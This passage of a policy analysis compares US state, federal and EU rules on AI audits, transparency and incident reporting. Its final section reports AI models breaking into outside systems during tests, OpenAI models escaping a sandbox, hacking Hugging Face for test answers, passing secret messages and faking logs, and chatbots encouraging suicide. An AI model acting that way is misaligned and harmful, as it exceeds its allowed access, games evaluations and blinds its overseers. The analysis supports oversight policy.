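| Main question | Do selection rates differ by race and sex? | Has the company followed the act and its own framework? | Has the company followed its own framework? | Are the company's measures good enough? |
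| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or its vendor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organizations |
| What the public sees | A summary of the results | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write weak ones than they have in Illinois. The auditor would still check only whether the company had followed its framework.

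For a very large developer, an independent verification organization (IVO) with a federal license would also judge whether the framework and the company's conduct were adequate. It would look at models that the company uses internally as well as those it sells. The process has several steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften the report before the government sees it.
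2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the under secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. The under secretary can see the full report on request and can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else gets the same results. These powers make the IVO regime much stronger than the Illinois audit.

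A company that refuses access or fails to respond to the IVO could owe up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not directly require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations, though the under secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Without such rules, a company could receive a bad report, explain why it disagreed and carry on, as long as the danger was not imminent.

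### What the federal test would leave out

The IVO must decide whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes easily. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would find a 1-in-1,000 chance of this disaster intolerable whatever the benefits. AI ethics advocates might ask whether the people exposed to the disaster would receive any of the $50 billion.

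Their more basic objection would be that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harms such as hiring discrimination. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it meets the usual threshold of casualties or damage from a single incident and the model has helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If thousands of employers used a frontier model to rank job applicants, and it selected women at 0.625 times the rate of men, a very large number of women could miss out on jobs, but the harm would meet none of these conditions. The IVO would have no duty to look for the problem, and if it found the problem by chance, the finding would have no bearing on the test.

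A discriminatory model could therefore pass. The definition weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk and does not mention other harms, so the model's usefulness to employers could count in its favor without its discrimination counting against it. The same is true of the Illinois audit, whose definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical. Conversely, a hiring tool with a perfect impact ratio could run on a model that explains how to culture a pathogen.

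A bias audit and a catastrophic-risk audit could each be worth having even though neither covers the other's subject. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how employers use AI, so it doesn't forbid bias audits. But buyers may misunderstand a favorable report, which could harm job applicants. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product runs on a federally assessed model, and an employer might assume the assessment covered fairness. Requiring reports to state prominently which harms the auditor did not examine would help, and catastrophic-risk advocates would lose nothing by it.

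Adding a bias test to the federal audit would be difficult because the impact ratio belongs to a particular use of a model and changes with the employer's instructions and the mix of applicants. An IVO could give a model thousands of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. This would catch gross bias, but it would not show whether a hospital in Chicago was hiring fairly. That would require an audit of the hospital, and the FRONTIER Act concerns only developers. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to ask narrow questions taken from existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a specific part of the Fair Housing Act. This advice is easier to apply to the hospital than to a general-purpose model with millions of uses.

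Neither American frontier audit gives affected people a role. The FRONTIER Act provides for panels to advise on IVO licenses, but they would include only experts in particular catastrophic risks. The people to consult about hiring software are fairly clearly applicants, including those with disabilities, and the groups that represent them. Whom to consult about an engineered pandemic is less clear, because it could affect everyone. Public health agencies and local emergency services would be a reasonable start, since they would have to respond to one.

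### Auditors whom the audited company pays

On auditing, the two camps agree most closely about who pays the auditor. An auditor who wants a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient, whether she is checking for racial bias or for help with weapons. Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, monitors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Some studies found that financial auditors did worse work when they hoped to sell the client other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

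The best evidence comes from a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the factory. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and had other inspectors recheck some of their work, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change in payment alone. Still, the experiment supports a recommendation from Raji and colleagues that a regulator or accrediting body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay.

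Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may end up "rubber stamping" its claims, and they would not let the audited company pay its auditor at AAL-3. For lower levels, they list alternatives such as payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend more research before choosing one. This caution is hard to justify for very large developers, which could easily afford a levy. Each audit would cost a few million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the $10 billion in AI spending that puts a company in that tier.

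Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act let the developer pick its compliance auditor and pay the fee, rather than adopting a common pool. Both also forbid either party to have a financial interest in the other, forbid payment that depends on the result, and require the report to disclose conflicts of interest. These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but she would probably still worry about losing next year's contract.

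The FRONTIER Act goes further for IVOs. License applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding sources and submit their testing methods for approval. The under secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company did not carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, because one that wrote a lenient report could lose its license and, with it, all its clients. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the license would have to be the main deterrent to lax verification.

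Someone must also check the auditors. Arnold and Toner's model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed and which can punish auditors who break its rules. Raji and colleagues had proposed a similar board for AI in 2022, and Brundage and colleagues called for an "auditor of auditors" in 2026. Few institutions have such clear support from both literatures, but the two sides would want different experts on the board. An AI ethics advocate would expect it to set standards for bias audits and to know civil rights law, while Brundage and colleagues focus on audits of frontier developers.

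The FRONTIER Act makes an under secretary in the Commerce Department responsible for licensing and supervision, rather than a separate board. The under secretary could act quickly, but would answer to a secretary who may also want American AI companies to grow. The bill therefore requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market. The office would count the licensed organizations, assess whether they could meet demand, identify threats to their independence and recommend changes. It could not discipline a weak IVO, but its reports would give Congress and the press a regular account from outside the executive branch. SB 315 has no licensing system, board or annual report of this kind.

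Strict independence also makes auditors harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialized outside organizations, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence. An IVO whose only income came equally from four clients would get 25% from each. It could stay under the limit by also auditing smaller AI companies, perhaps including vendors of hiring software.

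Large accounting firms could supply staff and would depend less on any one AI client, but they might not reassure AI ethics advocates. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping algorithmic auditing, and asks researchers to consider whose idea of auditing they are promoting. A firm used to checking paperwork might competently audit a company's framework without speaking to anyone the model had harmed.

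## What should AI companies have to publish?

Most people will never have an auditor's access to an AI company, so they depend on what it publishes. AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates both want the law to set a minimum for what companies must publish, but they agree on very little of what that minimum should include.

AI ethics advocates want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how much they paid the workers who labeled it, how much energy and water the training used, and how well a system performs for different groups of people. They also want people to be told when an automated system has helped decide whether they get a job or a loan. Only the employer or lender can tell them, which is why New York City's Local Law 144 puts that duty on employers.

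Catastrophic-risk advocates want developers to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the thresholds at which a result would delay or restrict a release. They also want developers to disclose how they protect model weights from theft and how they use unreleased models internally.

### Model cards and datasheets

Two proposals from the late 2010s strongly influenced the AI ethics list. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a sheet describing its characteristics, as electronic components do. The datasheet would explain why the dataset's creators assembled the data, what it contains, how they collected it and how they paid the people who did the work.

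Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Deborah Raji, followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for and gives its error rates separately for different groups. An overall average can hide large differences between groups. For example, if nine-tenths of the test photos for a face-matching system show lighter-skinned people, the system could be right 95% of the time overall but only 77% of the time for everyone else, compared with 97% for lighter-skinned people.

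Many AI companies publish a model card or technical report with a major release, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that these documents generally omit essential facts such as a model's size and architecture. Under California's SB 53, developers can also use a model card to report their findings on catastrophic risk, but the law does not require the card to give error rates for any group.

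### What the frontier laws require

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* describes the two kinds of document that SB 53 requires. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

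These larger developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a standing policy on catastrophic risk. It has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model will evade oversight. This covers nearly everything catastrophic-risk advocates ask for. The California Legislature lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

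The public sees a company's policy on internal use but not the findings of its assessments. Large developers send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Hochul signed an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table below.

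New York added some requirements of its own in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Unlike California's disclosure section, the act also lets the office write rules that require further publication in the interest of safety and transparency, so New York's list could grow without new legislation.

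| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Who also publishes a framework | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
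| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as SB 53 | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
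| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Introduced July 2026 |

According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's transparency report would cover a model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers would therefore have to publish some information about risk, which neither state law requires of them.

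A California or New York developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years. Readers will usually know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it was a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

The penalties are weak in both states. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces none of these penalties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, a developer that published a required document 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

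### California's training data law

None of these documents has to mention training data, data workers, energy or performance across groups. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data and took effect on the same day as SB 53. It applies to developers of any size whose generative AI systems are available to Californians, free or paid, and were released since the start of 2022. The only exemptions are for certain security tools, aircraft operation and military or national security systems made solely for federal bodies.

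The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 items that developers must summarize on their websites. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Origin: who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected and first used the data.
- Legal status: whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.
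- Content: how many data points there are, in ranges if necessary, what types they are and how they serve the system's purpose.
- Processing: whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated.

This covers a good part of a datasheet, but in much less detail. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the phrase "high-level summary" replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither identifies any specific dataset. An illustrator can learn from these disclosures that the training data includes copyrighted material, but not whether it includes her work.

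The law sets no penalty and names no enforcer, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. It also has no exemption for trade secrets, which prompted xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to sue California on December 29, 2025. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, forces it to speak in violation of the First, and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face" but thinks the suit is worth following for its constitutional arguments. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed.

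The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) backed AB 2013 in 2024 with arguments about unfair decisions in employment, housing and lending, and later planned to support California in the appeal. It now also offers catastrophic-risk advocates a reason to support the law. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this unless it discloses its data.

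That is a good reason for catastrophic-risk advocates to care about training data, whether or not filtering is the best safeguard. But AB 2013 as written would give them little, because a developer could satisfy the item on processing by stating that it removed harmful material. To judge whether the filter worked, someone would need to know which kinds of biology papers it removed and how many it missed, and some of that information is too sensitive to publish. A confidential report to a government laboratory would work better than a public summary.

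### The 2026 draft that would have kept only one kind of transparency

On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarks. The office noted that AB 2013 has no size threshold and brought up its effect on open-source developers.

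Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In practice, the difference was whether a federal requirement replaced the state law. Large developers would still have had to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes no equivalent federal duty to publish training data. Californians would have kept most of the disclosures that catastrophic-risk advocates want, but lost the state's main disclosure requirement addressing AI ethics advocates' concerns.

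The draft bill gave transparency to one camp and removed it from the other, which a legislator who asked only whether "the AI groups" wanted transparency would not have noticed. The sponsors could still fairly have called it a transparency bill. It even included a provision for labor advocates that required more disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs.

Catastrophic-risk advocates rejected the offer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption of state laws, partly because states had done more for consumers and children. Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed preemption. AI Now and its allies wanted the frontier disclosures without the ban on state laws, as their June letter showed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation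 bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a narrower clause. It would bar new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk in frontier models, and the Office of Rep. Trahan gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. AB 2013 is not among them and would probably survive, since it concerns training data and applies to developers of every size. (The wider fight over preemption involves much more than disclosure.)

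### What companies publish without a specific legal duty

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. The 2025 edition, the third, has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company responds to that use.

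Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven sent reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or publish more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The scores therefore reflect companies' cooperation with the researchers as well as how open they already were.

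The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. Job applicants rejected by an AI system don't have that leverage, because the customer is the employer.

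Some of the indicators match what each camp asks for. The counts in the next table come from 2025, before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect.

| Information | Camp that mainly asks for it | Companies that disclosed it (of 13) | California law that now covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of licensed training data | AI ethics | 1 | AB 2013, in summary |
| Size of the training data | AI ethics | 5 | AB 2013, in ranges |
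| Energy and water used in the final training run | AI ethics | 2 | None of these laws |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Both | 4 | SB 53, for catastrophic risks |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | Both | 5 | SB 53, in summary |
| Risk thresholds | Catastrophic risk | 7 | SB 53 |
| Measures against theft of model weights | Catastrophic risk | 8 | SB 53 |

Companies were already more willing to publish the information that catastrophic-risk advocates want, and SB 53 mostly requires the leading developers to keep publishing it. The information that AI ethics advocates want is scarcer, and the laws do less to make companies publish it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the 13 companies share little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models. The index has no separate indicator for performance across demographic groups,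 so it can't show how often companies still publish those results, which Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to report.

Wan and colleagues suggest reasons why companies don't publish this information. Companies that face copyright suits have good reason not to list their training data (Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion). Detailed reports on risk could help injured customers sue. Security is a less convincing excuse, at least at the level of detail the index requires. Anthropic and Google cite security to justify withholding other information, yet both describe how they protect their weights.

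The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and 55 were entirely new. The researchers also made several standards stricter, added companies that had never taken part and received half as many reports from companies. But some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was the third highest.

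The frontier laws set their threshold as an amount of computing, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for their final training run, and SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include this figure. The laws clearly cover OpenAI, but when a smaller developer near the threshold publishes no report, it is hard to tell whether the developer broke the law or isn't covered by it, as with a missing bias audit in New York City.

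The European Union requires every company that offers general-purpose models there to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The EU's code of practice only encourages them to consider publishing their other documentation. The public therefore has a clearer right to information about data than about safety, the reverse of what the 2026 American draft proposed. Wan and colleagues expect the European rule to improve disclosure about data, but their 2025 scores came too early to test this.

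### Can disclosure change what companies do?

People in both camps doubt that publication achieves much without binding standards. Both the 2023 summit communique and the 2026 Senate letter asked for more than disclosure. SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory, but the California Assembly's analysis says it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a company can promise little and still comply, as it can in Illinois.

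The company can also weaken its framework later if a planned release would breach it, then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could not fine the company for breaking a promise it had already changed. Critics would at least have both versions and the company's explanation.

Published promises have helped outsiders find failures. Wan and colleagues cite a check on companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which included securing model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they secured the weights. The index later found this information for 8 of 13 companies, some of which disclosed it because the researchers asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but they suggest that persistent questioning can get companies to disclose information when doing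 so takes little effort.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment on safety reporting from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which Google denied. They could make the accusation because the commitment was public, but they had no way to enforce it. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for publishing its transparency report late, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false statement about that framework. The maximum fine is low, but this is still a real improvement on a voluntary pledge.

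These examples all involve a missing document, which anyone can notice online. It is much harder to discover that a company skipped a test it claims to have run, or ran it badly. That takes an auditor or an employee with inside knowledge, and SB 53 does not require an audit.

AI ethics advocates have less to gain from this kind of enforcement. The frameworks cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer need not promise in one that its model will treat job applicants equally. Without that promise, California cannot fine the developer under SB 53 if the model discriminates. A similar duty for discrimination would require companies to publish error rates by group and a limit on how far those rates may differ. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed publishing the error rates.

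## Which incidents should companies have to report?

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, either in public use or inside the company, whereas a transparency report describes what a company knows about a model when it releases it. In SB 53, the California legislature gave incident reporting the broad purpose of monitoring the effects of AI after its release (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Yet when OpenAI models hacked another company in the summer of 2026, a state official said SB 53 did not require a report.

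### What reporting is for

Aviation shows why people report near misses. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

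The federal government created an incident reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. For accidents and certain serious incidents, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings.

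Cybersecurity reporting puts more weight on speed. A 2022 federal law directs the government's cybersecurity agency to collect reports of major attacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours, partly so that it can warn other likely targets. State laws also require a hacked company to tell the people whose data it lost.

Catastrophic-risk advocates benefit most from the early warnings. AI ethics advocates also need something like the breach notice, because people rejected by software for a job or a loan often don't know that anything went wrong. *Who Audits the Auditors?* called for standardized harm reporting for a similar reason, so that auditors would learn how systems affect people.

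### The databases that exist now

Most public knowledge of AI incidents currently comes from two collections whose operators cannot compel companies to provide information. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors check them and group articles about the same event into one entry. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents from the database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles. Its list contains thousands of events, including both incidents that led to harm and "hazards" that could plausibly have done so.

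Both collections depend heavily on the press. A robotaxi crash or a deepfake of a celebrity is likely to appear in them, while a screening tool that scores Black applicants lower may never get press coverage. A rising count could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are covering it. Events inside AI companies are even harder to find. In May 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters investigation described by Mission Local, but the public didn't learn of OpenAI's involvement for months.

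### Four legal definitions

A legal duty to report could fill these gaps, but only for the events that the law defines as incidents. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event, which Counsel Stack lists in its copy of the statute:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
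- a catastrophic risk, with its usual threshold of casualties or damage, materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition almost word for word, and Illinois SB 315 closely follows the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from the first and third, so any loss of control would count.

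The EU AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms in the last column below.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or a breach of model weights that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; any loss of control or breach of model weights; dangerous deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
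| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as RAISE | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under secretary of commerce, plus state attorneys general who opt in | National authorities for high-risk systems; the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |
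| Public access | No access to reports; anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | No access to reports; anonymized yearly summary from January 2028 | Confidential reports; anonymized yearly summary to Congress from January 2028 | No public register of reports |

All three American measures shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. California and New York can each accept an equivalent federal report instead of a state one, though New York would still get a copy under the New York State Senate's text.

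The European duties start at different times. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. That year, EU lawmakers also agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.

### Claude models in other companies' systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence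 that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require Anthropic to report any of this, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models did not deceive their developer.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because it doesn't define loss of control. On one reading, a model that attacks strangers' computers without permission is out of control. But a company could argue that the model was doing the hacking it had been told to do, that staff could have stopped it at any time, and that the mistake was in the network settings. A cautious lawyer would probably file a report, but the bill should make clear whether one is required.

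The EU definition is also unclear about break-ins. A break-in that injures no one is covered only if it counts as serious harm to property or as a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests a broad reading, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

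### OpenAI models at Hugging Face

OpenAI's case began with a test of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

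At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four categories, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far too small.

The deception category comes closer to fitting this incident. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED reported that it did. A later investigation by METR found that some agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. That report came out in late August, after Snow had testified.

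Faking a log to avoid detection looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. It is less clear whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't explain. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is far from killing 50 people. But the models had shown they could escape, coordinate and attack a company on their own, which is close to what the legislature feared. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every hack connected with an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the faked logs made this incident reportable.

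The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, since models escaping a sandbox is an obvious example of lost control. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That could have been well before its public announcement on July 21, because the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May.

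OpenAI filed a serious incident report with European authorities. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the EU AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The disagreement matters because a company that considers its reports voluntary can stop filing them. By November the European Commission had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the episode as a first test of the new powers.

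### A suicide and a biased hiring tool

At least eight states have sued OpenAI, with claims that include ChatGPT coaching people to kill themselves (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Suppose a user dies by suicide after weeks of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged it.

The American definitions may not cover this death. The developer has not lost control of the model in the usual sense, because the chatbot was talking to a customer, as intended, and the company could have shut it off. The death doesn't fit the catastrophic category either, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a *single* incident. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, the developer could plausibly say that none of the deaths was a critical safety incident. This holds for the FRONTIER Act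 as well as the state laws.

The EU definition covers deaths that an AI system indirectly leads to, so a suicide in Europe after conversations with a chatbot could qualify. The company would probably dispute the link between the conversations and the death. For high-risk systems, companies must report once a link is reasonably likely, which is a much lower standard of proof than a court would want. The act itself has no equally detailed rule for general-purpose models, so their developers have more room to wait before reporting.

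If a hiring tool rejected Black applicants at a much higher rate than equally qualified white ones, no American frontier law would require a report, because the harm is neither physical nor catastrophic and the vendor probably isn't a frontier developer. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful general-purpose models, but only incidents that meet the same definition.

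Under the EU AI Act, hiring software is high-risk and racial discrimination breaches a duty that protects fundamental rights. From December 2027, the vendor would therefore have to report such discrimination to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But a vendor that never compares rejection rates by race can truthfully say it knew of nothing to report, so the reporting duty works best where someone also has to test for bias.

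| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter outside systems during tests | No | Probably, depending on the meaning of "loss of control" | Unclear |
| OpenAI models escape and hack Hugging Face | California says no; the faked logs make it arguable | Yes | Disputed; OpenAI filed a report |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | No | No | Probably, if the link is reasonably likely |
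| A hiring tool rejects applicants by race | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 |

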